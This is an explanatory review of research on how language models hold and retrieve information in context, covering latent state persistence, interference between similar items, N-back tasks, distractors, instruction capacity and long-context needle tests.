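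Models trained to write only every second or every fourth orientation also did no better than guessing. The theory does not explain this failure, since a model can combine a few rotations in one pass. Training probably failed to find a way to do so.

Written steps do not guarantee success. He and colleagues described the same task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When it could finish its reasoning, the largest model got 62 percent right with four rotations and 29 percent with eight. With filler or no reasoning, no model exceeded 3 percent.

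On ordinary mathematics problems, erasing the reasoning lowered the accuracy of open models by 52 to 82 percentage points. They still solved 13 to 33 percent of a set of 500 problems in a single pass. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning made almost no difference, because the last pass only has to find the sentence that states the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing all the reasoning. Nobody knows the theoretical limit for these problems, so part of the drop could come from how unusual the altered text was for the model.

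*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues instead that the important work happens in a model's internal vectors. It cites studies in which those vectors indicated whether an answer would be correct before the text had stated it, so that software could stop the reasoning early with little loss. It also cites looped transformers, which run the same layers several times and need less written reasoning. Both findings are compatible with the fixed-depth argument, because a single pass can finish the last few steps of a problem and looping adds depth by rerunning layers.

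### Thinking of a number

Writing also matters when a model only has to make a choice and stick to it, which takes no long computation. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on models from 2024 and early 2025 in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*.

In the first, the user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. A standard reply confirms that it has done so, and the user asks whether the number is 1, or 2, and so on, with each question in a separate conversation. The researchers asked each question 200 times. If the model had settled on one number, the ten probabilities of a "yes" would add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, because they answered no to nearly every question. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reached 0.64. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with 1.085,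 but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. It was probably responding to how likely a guess was to be right.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why such a test could hardly have come out otherwise. A model's weights and the tokens so far determine its internal state. If every conversation begins with exactly the same text, the state before the question is the same every time, so the model cannot have chosen 3 in one conversation and 8 in the next, and could only favor the same number in all of them. Asking the model afterward what it had chosen does not settle whether it had chosen a number, because the question adds tokens and produces a new state.

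The second experiment is a version of Twenty Questions. The model supposedly picks an object and then answers up to 250 questions that compare it with others, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. A game fails as soon as none of the 60 possible objects fits all the answers. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5 percent of its games without a contradiction.

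Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to the missing object, but their control experiment weakens that explanation. GPT-4o finished 21 percent of the games when they told it at every step which object it had chosen, and 27.5 percent when they also gave it the correct rankings. It still failed most games with everything it needed in the context, so many of the contradictions must come from errors in comparing objects.

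The third experiment adapts a mathematical magic trick. The model is told to think of four numbers, then to duplicate, move and remove them. If it follows the instructions correctly, the last remaining number matches one it set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, most models produced a match in fewer than 6 percent of 150 trials, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, in 26 percent. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time, o3-mini in 96.7 percent of trials and o4-mini in 36 percent. A reasoning model can succeed without holding any numbers from the start, because it can pick four in its private reasoning when the final question arrives and work through all the instructions there.

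Models can, however, accurately recall information in the text. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave classic memory tests to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All nine repeated lists of 20 digits perfectly, while the human participants averaged 6.88 digits.

### Keeping a secret in Hangman

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that an agent can't reliably host the game if it sees only the public conversation. Suppose that after a few guesses, the visible letters fit both "jazz" and "fuzz". If the player now guesses A, the correct reply depends on the secret word, but the agent's input is the same in both cases, so it can't give the right reply for both.

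The proof allows one exception, a model that always chooses the same word, such as "jazz", and can answer consistently because its weights determine the word. But a model could not keep a different secret in each game unless something in the text distinguished the games.

To test this, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model for its secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word that still fitted the game so far. The model passed if it confirmed only its own word. The table gives the share of 50 games that each model passed.

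| What the model could read at each turn | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Also all its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Also a short private note, rewritten every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The private note usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning. Four memory systems that store and search past conversations did no better than the public conversation alone, because none of them had recorded the secret.

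### What models carry without writing it

Interpretability research shows that models do carry unwritten information from token to token. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method that finds, for each word in the vocabulary, the pattern in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the pattern for "nine" appeared during the copying, and the pattern for "seven" appeared in later layers. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, the planned rhyme was present at the start of the line, and replacing it with another word changed the whole line.

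In one test, researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, which shows that the pattern causes the result. These patterns cover only a few dozen concepts at a time. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

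This evidence contradicts any general claim that models hold nothing outside the text, but it is consistent with the fixed-depth argument, because the nine and the seven appeared in successive layers, as the lookups in the pointer example would. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that information spreads within a single pass, without the recurrent loops of the brain. In another experiment, Claude silently picked a sport, and the researchers could read "soccer" just before it answered, but a reading that late does not show when Claude chose.

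Two other studies suggest that models often settle such choices late or base them on what they have already written. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gave models two documents that supported different answers. Researchers could identify which document a Qwen model was following from its residual stream almost perfectly while the model formed its answer, but much less well at the end of the prompt. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, examined how a model's answer to one yes-or-no question about something affects its next answer about the same thing. In all 22 open models, the first answer left a direction in the residual stream that shifted the second. Removing that direction eliminated at least 83 percent of the effect. In the object game, earlier answers could therefore influence later ones without the model having any object in mind.

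A small amount of unwritten information therefore lasts as long as the cache does, at the layers where the model computed it. None of these studies shows a current model making a free choice, keeping it unwritten through several turns and acting on it consistently. Huang and colleagues' result on that point comes from older models, but the reason Shkolnikov gives also applies to newer ones.

### What happens to reasoning between turns

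Reasoning models write most of their steps in a separate part of the output that users often do not see. Those tokens also take up space in the context window. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning in each of 50 calls produces 100,000 tokens, half of a 200,000-token window.

Companies have therefore often deleted old reasoning. In 2025, the developer interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic let a harness send reasoning back to the model between tool calls, but normally dropped it after the next user message. Baldelli and colleagues found that ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all failed to keep a secret word in their chat products. Anthropic changed its default with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so that earlier reasoning stays in the context after a new user message. A harness can now preserve it with OpenAI's models too, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra in September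 2026.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) separates the benefit of writing new reasoning from the benefit of keeping old reasoning. The agent in the study had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Background events occasionally switched a file's lock. The agent was told which file had changed but not whether it was now locked, though it could always work this out from the history in its context.

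Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke a lock in 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file. When it reasoned at every step, the figure was 1.4 to 2.3 percent, whether or not it kept its earlier reasoning. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning reduced the rate from 4.6 to 1.7 percent. Preserving the reasoning made a much larger difference in ARC-AGI-3, probably because an agent can recompute the state of a lock from a few lines but may need dozens of moves to work out the rules of an unknown game again.

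Old reasoning can also mislead a model. Mouseli and Moayedi selected cases where a retained note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then announced a change that locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when its notes were missing. New reasoning reduced the number only to 21. In all 21 cases, the same file's lock had also changed earlier in the history. In a repeat of the test, numbering the announcements in order reduced the errors from 26 to 13, although the numbers gave no information about the locks.

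## How similar items in the window interfere with each other

An agent's context often holds several versions of the same fact, such as a file before and after an edit, or a deadline and the date that replaced it. The versions look alike, and the model has to pick the current one. In proactive interference, as psychologists call it, older material disrupts recall of newer material. In language models, it can cause errors even when the context fills only a small part of the window.

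### Recalling the latest of many values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a long stream of updates to 46 keys, which were categories such as visual art and landform. Each key received between 3 and 400 values, mixed at random with updates to the other keys: "visual art: Pollock; landform: moraine; visual art: Basquiat". At the end, the model had to give the latest value of every key. A person with the text at hand could do this by reading backward until every key had appeared.

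Most models did well with 3 updates per key and worse as the number grew. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 to 20 lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. At 400 updates, all but one of the medium-sized models scored zero. With few updates, wrong answers were mostly values the same key had held shortly before its last one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the stream, and with the most updates, the models also gave values that had never appeared.

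More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a test with a fixed input length. All 46 keys received the same number of updates, but the number of keys the question asked for varied. Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, got almost everything right when it had to report two keys and less than 5 percent right when it had to report all 46. Input length can't explain this drop, but the number of old values per key was also fixed, so the test mainly shows that a model does worse when it has to pick out the latest values of many keys in one answer.

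Longer values also reduced accuracy. With 20 updates per key, joining ten words into each value pushed every model below 40 percent. The order of the updates affected accuracy as well. When all updates to a key came in one block, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a certain number of updates, which varied by model, and then dropped abruptly to almost zero.

Wang and Sun also found that, across 30 open models, larger models tended to be more resistant to interference, while context window length had no detectable effect. Size and window length together explained only 26 percent of the differences in resistance between models.

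Telling a model to ignore old values hardly helped. Wang and Sun inserted instructions such as "Forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the stream, which changed accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates. The wrong answers then clustered on the values just before the instruction. In another version, the models first had to state where the answer would be. They correctly said it was at the end, but were no better at retrieving it. Reasoning models did not generally do better than their non-reasoning counterparts.

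The only method that worked for Wang and Sun was inserting a fake exchange 120 updates before the end. In it, the user asked for the current values and the assistant gave made-up answers. The next user message presented the remaining updates as a new task. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates per key as it normally did with 30 to 45.

### Why the decline follows the logarithm

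The softmax in attention offers a simple explanation for the shape of this curve. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, analyze a one-layer model that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Suppose the current value scores Δ points above each of k old values. Then

probability of copying the current value = 1 / (1 + k·e^(−Δ))

With Δ = 3, the probability is 80 percent with 5 old values, 67 with 10, 50 with 20, 33 with 40 and 20 with 80. Each doubling lowers the probability by 13 to 17 percentage points, so the curve is nearly straight when the number of old values is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The current value's score stays the same, but the old values together take up more of the attention. Large models have many layers that can correct such a mixture, so the formula explains the shape of the curve better than it predicts any model's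 accuracy.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the current value was still available inside the model by using probes, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an outdated answer, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 85 percent, compared with 3 to 6 percent with shuffled labels. On these failures, the share of attention going to old values rather than the current one was 19 percentage points higher than on correct answers.

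The researchers then raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones in selected heads. In five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 5–47 percent to 81–95 percent. The method requires knowing in advance which value is current, so it shows what causes the errors but is not a practical fix. Repeating the current value before the question worked better than changing the scores in the Qwen and Mistral models, and worse in Llama and Gemma.

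A correct statement that something is out of date can still mislead a model. Guo and colleagues placed a sentence in a dialogue saying that an earlier preference no longer applied. Qwen2.5-7B gave an outdated answer 15 percent of the time when the sentence was far from the question and 37 percent of the time when it was close, with the rest of the dialogue unchanged. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either case.

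### How newer models do

Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test that included newer models. Their test was easier in one respect, because the model had to report one value instead of 46. That value had replaced 256 earlier ones. The control prompts had the same number of words, but with neutral text in place of the earlier values, so they contained nothing the model could confuse with the answer.

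| Model | Correct with 256 old values | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 36 | 34 to 36 of 36 |
| GPT-4o | 3 or 4 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 34 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

The two older models' results are cleaner evidence of interference than the fixed-length test, because only the old values differ between the columns. The three newer models reasoned at length before answering and had almost no trouble. Newer reasoning models also did well when they had to act on revised information. In simulated bookings with changing budgets, group sizes and withdrawn requests, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. In almost all the other cases, the answer was unfinished or in an unusable format.

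Models from 2026 still often failed when each update depended on earlier ones. Guo and colleagues wrote logs in which 16 parcels moved between 16 slots over 2,048 operations. An operation might rotate the contents of slots 10, 9, 13 and 1, and some operations did not count because they were canceled or were only tests. Asked which parcel was now in a certain slot, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and hit its output limit of 128,000 tokens on another 9. Both got all 40 right when they were given the final contents of the slots. The logs were only about 52,000 to 67,000 tokens long.

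Guo and colleagues point out that Opus's 13 wrong answers all named a parcel that had been in the slot earlier. This is weak evidence of interference, because after so many operations almost every parcel has been in almost every slot, so any wrong guess would probably name an earlier occupant. A follow-up test was more informative. Sol had failed all four pilot logs, but solved all four when the researchers removed the operations that did not affect the answer. In a larger run that stopped early for lack of funds, it solved all 18 of the simplified logs for which results came back. Sol could therefore follow the relevant operations but had trouble picking them out from hundreds of similar lines. The samples are small, and both models now have successors.

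### Remembering the first value better than the last

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) used the same kind of stream, with up to 300 values per key, but asked for either the first value or the latest. Recall of the first value is subject to retroactive interference, in which new material disrupts recall of old material. Averaged over 39 models, accuracy on the first value was 96 percent with 50 values per key and 25 percent with 300. Accuracy on the latest value fell from 94 percent with 3 values per key to 3 percent with 300. All 39 models resisted retroactive interference better than proactive interference, in which old material disrupts recall of new material.

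Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention favors early tokens because every later token can attend to them, as with attention sinks, but they did not examine the models' internals to check this. The difference between models also makes it unlikely that architecture alone is responsible. Out of a maximum of about 188, o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 186 for the first value and 22 for the latest, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170.

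Their results also contradict part of Wang and Sun's. Model size explained 49 percent of the differences in how well models recalled the first value, but only 6 percent for the latest value, which is the ability that Wang and Sun had linked to size. Chattaraj and Raj attribute this to the larger number of mixture-of-experts models in their sample. Such a model uses only some of its weights for each token, so its total size overstates its capacity. The size figures are also doubtful, because companies rarely publish them and the study assigns the same 2.5 trillion parameters to GPT-5 and to GPT-5 nano, a much cheaper model that is almost certainly far smaller. Wang and Sun restricted their analysis to open models, so their finding on size is more reliable.

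The two studies also disagree about which old values the models return by mistake. With few updates, Wang and Sun's models tended to return a value from just before the last one, as did Guo and colleagues' models, while Chattaraj and Raj's returned values from near the start.

### N-back and lures

The N-back task, which dates from 1958, is a standard psychological test for this kind of confusion in people. A person sees a series of letters and says for each one whether it matches the letter N positions earlier. In the 2-back task, the last letter of the series R, T, K, R is not a match, because the letter two positions back is T. The last R is called a lure because the R three positions back makes it tempting to say yes. People do worse as N grows, and their false alarms cluster on lures, which suggests that they remember the letter but confuse its position.

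*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) tested the model behind the first ChatGPT on n-back tasks and found that its performance declined from 1-back to 3-back much as human performance does. This was surprising because the model had the whole series in its input. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) questioned whether models were doing the task at all. It sorted them into three levels of performance and found that they also differed in how well they understood the task and kept to it, so part of the performance gap was not due to memory.

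In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), models had to remember positions on a grid. Whether Qwen2.5-7B was asked to do the 1-back, 2-back or 3-back task, its preference for "match" fitted the correct 1-back answers best. A low score on 3-back can therefore come from a model that compares each item with the one just before it. Smaller grids, which repeat positions more often and so produce more lures, were also harder than larger ones.

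### Finding the right letter and misreading it

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested two explanations for the decline. In the precision account, attention cannot single out the position N steps back and some of it lands on the neighbors, so sharper attention should help. In the interference account, attention finds the right letter, but the contents of other letters mix into the decision, so removing that content should help more than sharpening attention.

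Gong used 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. Each test series had 24 letters, four of them lures, and followed three solved examples. The correct answers to earlier letters appeared in the prompt, so that one mistake could not cause another. To measure performance, Gong used d′, a standard measure that corrects for a tendency to say yes or no:

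d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion to its position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. With 81 percent hits and 23 percent false alarms, d′ is 0.88 + 0.74 = 1.62, compared with 0 for guessing.

The median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, the models answered "match" for 79 percent of the lures next to the target position, but for only 4 percent of other non-matches. Drift to an easier task does not explain the result here, because the answers fitted a different N better than the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at 4-back or above.

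Gong then used activation patching to identify the attention heads most important for the task, and checked where they attended when the model missed a real match. The heads attended to the wrong place in a median of only 16 percent of misses at 2-back, 7 percent at 3-back and 8 percent at 4-back. In the other misses, either the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer, or it pointed to the right one and later layers lost it.

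In more than 90 percent of false alarms on lures, by contrast, a neighboring position received more attention than the target. Gong's explanation is that the heads attend to earlier copies of the current letter, and on a lure trial the copy is in the wrong place. To avoid the error, the model has to detect that the copy is, for example, three positions back instead of two. A probe on the models' internal vectors could make this distinction almost perfectly. Gong scored the probe and the models by how often each would rate a random match above a random lure, where 50 percent is chance. At 2-back, the probe reached 100 percent and the models' own answers 63 percent.

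Gong tested both accounts by intervening on the models. To sharpen attention, Gong divided the scores of the top three heads by a number below 1 before the softmax. To reduce interference, Gong found the directions in the residual stream that encode which letter an item is, then removed half of the component along those directions from every earlier letter except the target. The table gives the median change in d′ across models at 2-back to 4-back, except for the removal of the target's identity, which Gong tested only at 2-back and 3-back.

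| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the other letters' identity | +0.60 |
| Remove random directions instead | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's identity instead | −1.54 |
| Disable the ten most important heads | −0.93 |

Removing the other letters' identity improved performance in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. Across the 2-back and 3-back tests, it lowered the median false-alarm rate from 23 to 9 percent and left the hit rate almost unchanged, at 81 and 83 percent. Sharpening helps so little because a head that already gives most of its attention to the target can't give it much more. The content of the other letters reaches the decision through many heads in many layers. Like the rerouted attention of Guo and colleagues, the method requires knowing the right position in advance, so it can't serve as a remedy.

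Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, fits the interference account less well. Its top heads attended elsewhere on 68 percent of the misses at 2-back and on 51 percent at 3-back. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the five that Gong examined may not show where the whole model attends. Disabling the ten most important heads lowered Qwen2.5-14B's d′ by only about 0.2. However, removing the competing letters improved its performance more than that of most other models, raising its d′ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38.

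Gong also trained small transformers from scratch on the task. Single-layer models did worse as N grew, but adding a second layer with a residual stream removed the decline, and these models reached a d′ above 4.5 at every N. The limit therefore does not come from the transformer architecture itself. The pretrained models have enough layers for the task but have evidently not learned to use them for it, perhaps because ordinary text rarely requires counting exact distances between letters.

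Gong's models attend to the target on most misses, while those of Guo and colleagues drift toward old values. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. An old value of the same variable matches the question as well as the current one does, so a head that searches by content finds many candidates, just as it does on a lure trial. In both studies, the information needed for the right answer was present inside the model, but the answer did not reflect it. Neither study examined the internals of a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and Gong's series were only 24 letters long.

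### Why the first distractors do most of the damage

Interference also occurs when the competing texts share a subject without being versions of the same fact. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, asked models questions whose answer was in one passage among many, in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The other passages were either hard or weak distractors. Hard distractors were Wikipedia passages on the question's subject that did not contain the answer. Weak distractors were either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated filler text that began "The grass is green." The researchers kept the context length constant and varied the share of hard distractors from 0 to 100 percent.

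Gao and colleagues found that the first 10 percent of hard distractors usually caused far more than 10 percent of the total loss in accuracy, the share expected if every distractor did equal harm. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, that first 10 percent caused 58 percent of the loss. The pattern held in most combinations of model, dataset and length.

They explain it with the softmax. Let p be the share of distractors that are hard. Let a and b be what the distractors would add to the softmax total, relative to the right passage, if they were all weak or all hard, and let c stand for everything else in the prompt. The right passage then receives

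attention share = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)·a + p·b + c)

In Llama-3.1-8B, weak distractors scored 7 to 10 points below the right passage, while hard ones scored only 2 to 3 points below it. The average gap between the two kinds was 5.83 points. Because attention grows exponentially with score, a hard distractor draws about 340 times (e^5.83) as much attention as a weak one of the same length. In a long context, making 1 percent of the distractors hard cuts the right passage's attention to about 23 percent of what it was. Making 10 percent hard cuts it to about 3 percent, so adding more hard distractors can reduce it only slightly further.

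The formula overstates the effect on answers. It predicts that 97 percent of the loss of attention occurs as the share of hard distractors rises from 0 to 10 percent, but Qwen2.5-7B showed only 58 percent of its loss in accuracy over that range. Models evidently do not need a large share of attention on a passage to use it. Sharpening attention by dividing all scores by 0.9 did not help either. Gao and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy at every share of hard distractors, probably because the model's weights had adapted to the normal scale during training.

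This pattern matters for systems that search for documents and then filter the results. Gao and colleagues started with 131,000 tokens, of which 80 percent were hard distractors, and removed these step by step. In a comparison test, they started with 20 percent hard distractors and removed random passages. Both procedures improved accuracy by the same amount until the context had shrunk to about 47,000 tokens, so the gain up to that point came from the shorter context. Removing hard distractors helped more than removing random passages only in the last step, when the share of hard distractors fell from 44 to 3 percent.

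The softmax formula does not explain all of this. Under the formula, lowering the share of hard distractors should have much the same effect as shortening the context, since both reduce the number of strong competitors. In another experiment, however, accuracy was about the same with 20, 50 and 80 percent hard distractors at equal length, and shortening the context improved it in every case. Longer contexts must therefore also lower accuracy for some reason other than the number of strong competitors. The next section covers this effect and Chroma's tests of distractors. Gao and colleagues tested only question answering, and the largest model in their main results has 80 billion parameters.

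### How many instructions a model can follow at once

An agent's standing instructions are also similar items that compete for attention. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) measured how many instructions a model can follow at once, using the simplest possible rules. Each rule replaces one word with another, and the model applies the whole list to a meaningless text of random words. A program can check every replacement, and no rule makes another harder to follow.

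Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in 2,958 requests with about 640,000 replacements. The model could hold 37 or 38 replacement rules while making 95 percent of the replacements correctly. When every word of the text needed replacing, the number dropped to 18 or 19. The rules took up only a few hundred tokens of the model's 128,000-token window.

A model with a capacity of 38 rules at 95 percent accuracy would produce only 14 percent (0.95^38) of its texts without mistakes if each text called for every rule once and the errors were independent. Kutomanov's review of earlier work includes a case that fits this arithmetic. When one prompt gave GPT-4o ten formatting requirements, such as a word limit and a ban on commas, it met each of them 85 percent of the time. It met all ten in 21 percent of its answers, close to the 20 percent (0.85^10) expected if the errors were independent.

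Other tests in the review used more rules and more capable models. In IFScale, a 2025 test, models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report, and the best of 20 models included 68 percent when given all 500. Some reasoning models were nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while other models lost accuracy steadily from the start. In a 2026 test of five models with 10 to 160 rules, almost every answer broke at least one rule by the time there were 80. Another test used real instructions for agents, each with about 12 requirements, and even the best model met all the requirements in fewer than 30 percent of the instructions.

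Kutomanov objects that these tests mix a model's capacity for instructions with the difficulty of the task. A report that has to contain 500 business terms is harder to write than one with 10, whatever the model's capacity, and formatting rules restrict one another because they all apply to the same text. The word-replacement test avoids this problem, but so far it has been used to measure the limit in only one old model, on a task with no practical use. The size of the limit in current models is therefore uncertain. One earlier result suggests that part of the difficulty is retrieval. In conversations of up to 20 turns, where users had introduced requirements one at a time, repeating all of them at the end raised the share of requirements that models met by 22 percentage points.

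### Comparison with human limits

The resemblance to human working memory is closest in the N-back task, where both people and models do worse as N grows and make most of their false alarms on lures. Gong connects the models' errors to theories of human working memory in which items remain available but compete when they are used. Wang and Sun found a parallel to people's tendency to remember fewer long words than short ones. In these tests, models mostly err by confusing items they have seen. Chattaraj and Raj found that invented values made up less than 1 percent of the errors, although Wang and Sun saw more of them at the highest loads.

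As earlier items accumulate, people's recall of the latest item gets worse but then levels off, while the accuracy of 2025 models kept falling until it reached zero. Wang and Sun cite a 2009 study by Klaus Oberauer and Vockenberg, who attribute the leveling off to people's ability to detach an outdated value from its cue before they store the new one. A model has no such step, since old values stay in the context until the harness removes them. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no decline with up to 256 old values, so for a single value the limit is now at least beyond what this test can measure.

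Telling people that some of the material no longer matters also makes it interfere less with the rest, but the same kind of instruction barely helped Wang and Sun's models. The direction of interference differs between people and models too. In comparable experiments, new material usually disrupts people's memory of old material more than old material disrupts their memory of new.

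## How well models find a distant fact

Similar items do not explain every failure in a long context. Gao, Chen and Huang found that accuracy fell as their contexts grew, even when the share of hard distractors stayed the same. To study the effect of length, researchers hide one fact in a long text and ask the model for it. They have refined this test since 2023, mostly by removing features that made it too easy. The early scores are out of date because companies have replaced the models tested, but the test designs still matter for interpreting a high score today.

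### Needle tests and "Lost in the Middle"

Greg Kamradt, an AI developer, published the best-known needle test in November 2023. Kamradt added a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park to essays by the investor Paul Graham, then asked the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. Kamradt varied only the length of the text and the position of the sentence. GPT-4 Turbo, which had a window of 128,000 tokens, found the sentence reliably in texts of up to about 73,000 tokens. In longer texts it often missed the sentence when it was between 7 and 50 percent of the way through, but still found it at the very start.

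Models sometimes missed a question even though they could find the sentence. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 answered only 27 percent of such questions correctly, but 98 percent when Anthropic made it begin its reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". Without that opening, the model tended not to base an answer on a single sentence unrelated to the text around it.

Nelson Liu and colleagues had published *Lost in the Middle* a few months before Kamradt's test. They gave models a question and 10 to 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors that a search program had returned for the same question. With 20 passages, or about 4,000 tokens, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 76 percent of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 54 percent when it came tenth and 63 percent when it came last. Accuracy plotted against position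 forms a U. Without any passages, the model got 56 percent right from what it had learned in training, so having the answer in the tenth passage did not help.

Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite later studies that found the same curve for questions that combine several facts, and a larger drop in languages other than English. They also note that large models reading natural text usually do better with the end of the context than with the beginning.

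### RULER and NoLiMa

RULER, which Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia released in 2024, made the search harder. Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, describe it as 13 tasks in four categories: retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering. In the retrieval tasks, the text contains many needles of the same form, such as a number for each of many keywords, and the model has to find one or several of them. In the tracing task, the text assigns a value to a variable, copies that variable to another and so on, and the model has to list all the variables with that value. In the aggregation tasks, the model has to find the most common words in a long list.

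Hsieh and colleagues also defined a model's effective context length as the longest input at which its average score stays above 85.6 percent. The threshold is the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model, on 4,000-token inputs. GPT-4 scored 87.0 percent at 64,000 tokens and 81.2 percent at 128,000, so its effective length was 64,000, half the length it accepted. Most of the other models also fell below the threshold before reaching their advertised limits. The measure is coarse because the test lengths double at each step, so a difference of a few points can halve the result.

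In both tests, the question usually shares words with the sentence that answers it. An attention head can then match "San Francisco" in the question to "San Francisco" in the text, much as an induction head matches a repeated token. NoLiMa, a 2025 test by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, removes this overlap. One question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. GPT-4o scored about 99 percent on very short texts and 70 percent at 32,000 tokens, where most of the other models had fallen below half of their short-text scores.

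### Context Rot

NoLiMa tests knowledge as well as search. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) calculates that 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs depend on outside facts, such as the museum's location. Chroma wanted to vary the length of the text without changing the difficulty of the question. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, at 8 text lengths and 11 needle positions.

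In the first experiment, every needle answered its question without outside knowledge, but some were less similar to the question in wording and meaning than others. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. Chroma wrote eight needles for it and measured how similar each was to the question with embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors that represent their meaning. The scores ranged from 0.445 to 0.775, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The better models found even the least similar needles in short texts. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for less similar needles. The needle's position in the text made no notable difference.

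Chroma then took a needle that models usually found and added distractors. The needle was a classmate's best writing tip, which was to write every week. One distractor was a professor's tip, and another was the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the text. Some distractors misled models much more often than others. When they failed, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tended to reply that the text contained no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

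Two experiments changed the text around the needle. In Paul Graham's essays, needles about writing advice were harder to find than needles about search software, presumably because the writing advice blended in. In research papers, the needle's subject hardly mattered, and Chroma drew no general conclusion from the two collections. Shuffling the text's sentences made the needle easier to find, on average across the 18 models. Chroma had expected the opposite, since a stray sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay, and has no explanation for the result.

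To get closer to ordinary use, Chroma took 306 questions about past chats from the LongMemEval test. Each model answered them once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did much better with the short version. Reasoning before answering helped with both versions but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chats did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although they did.

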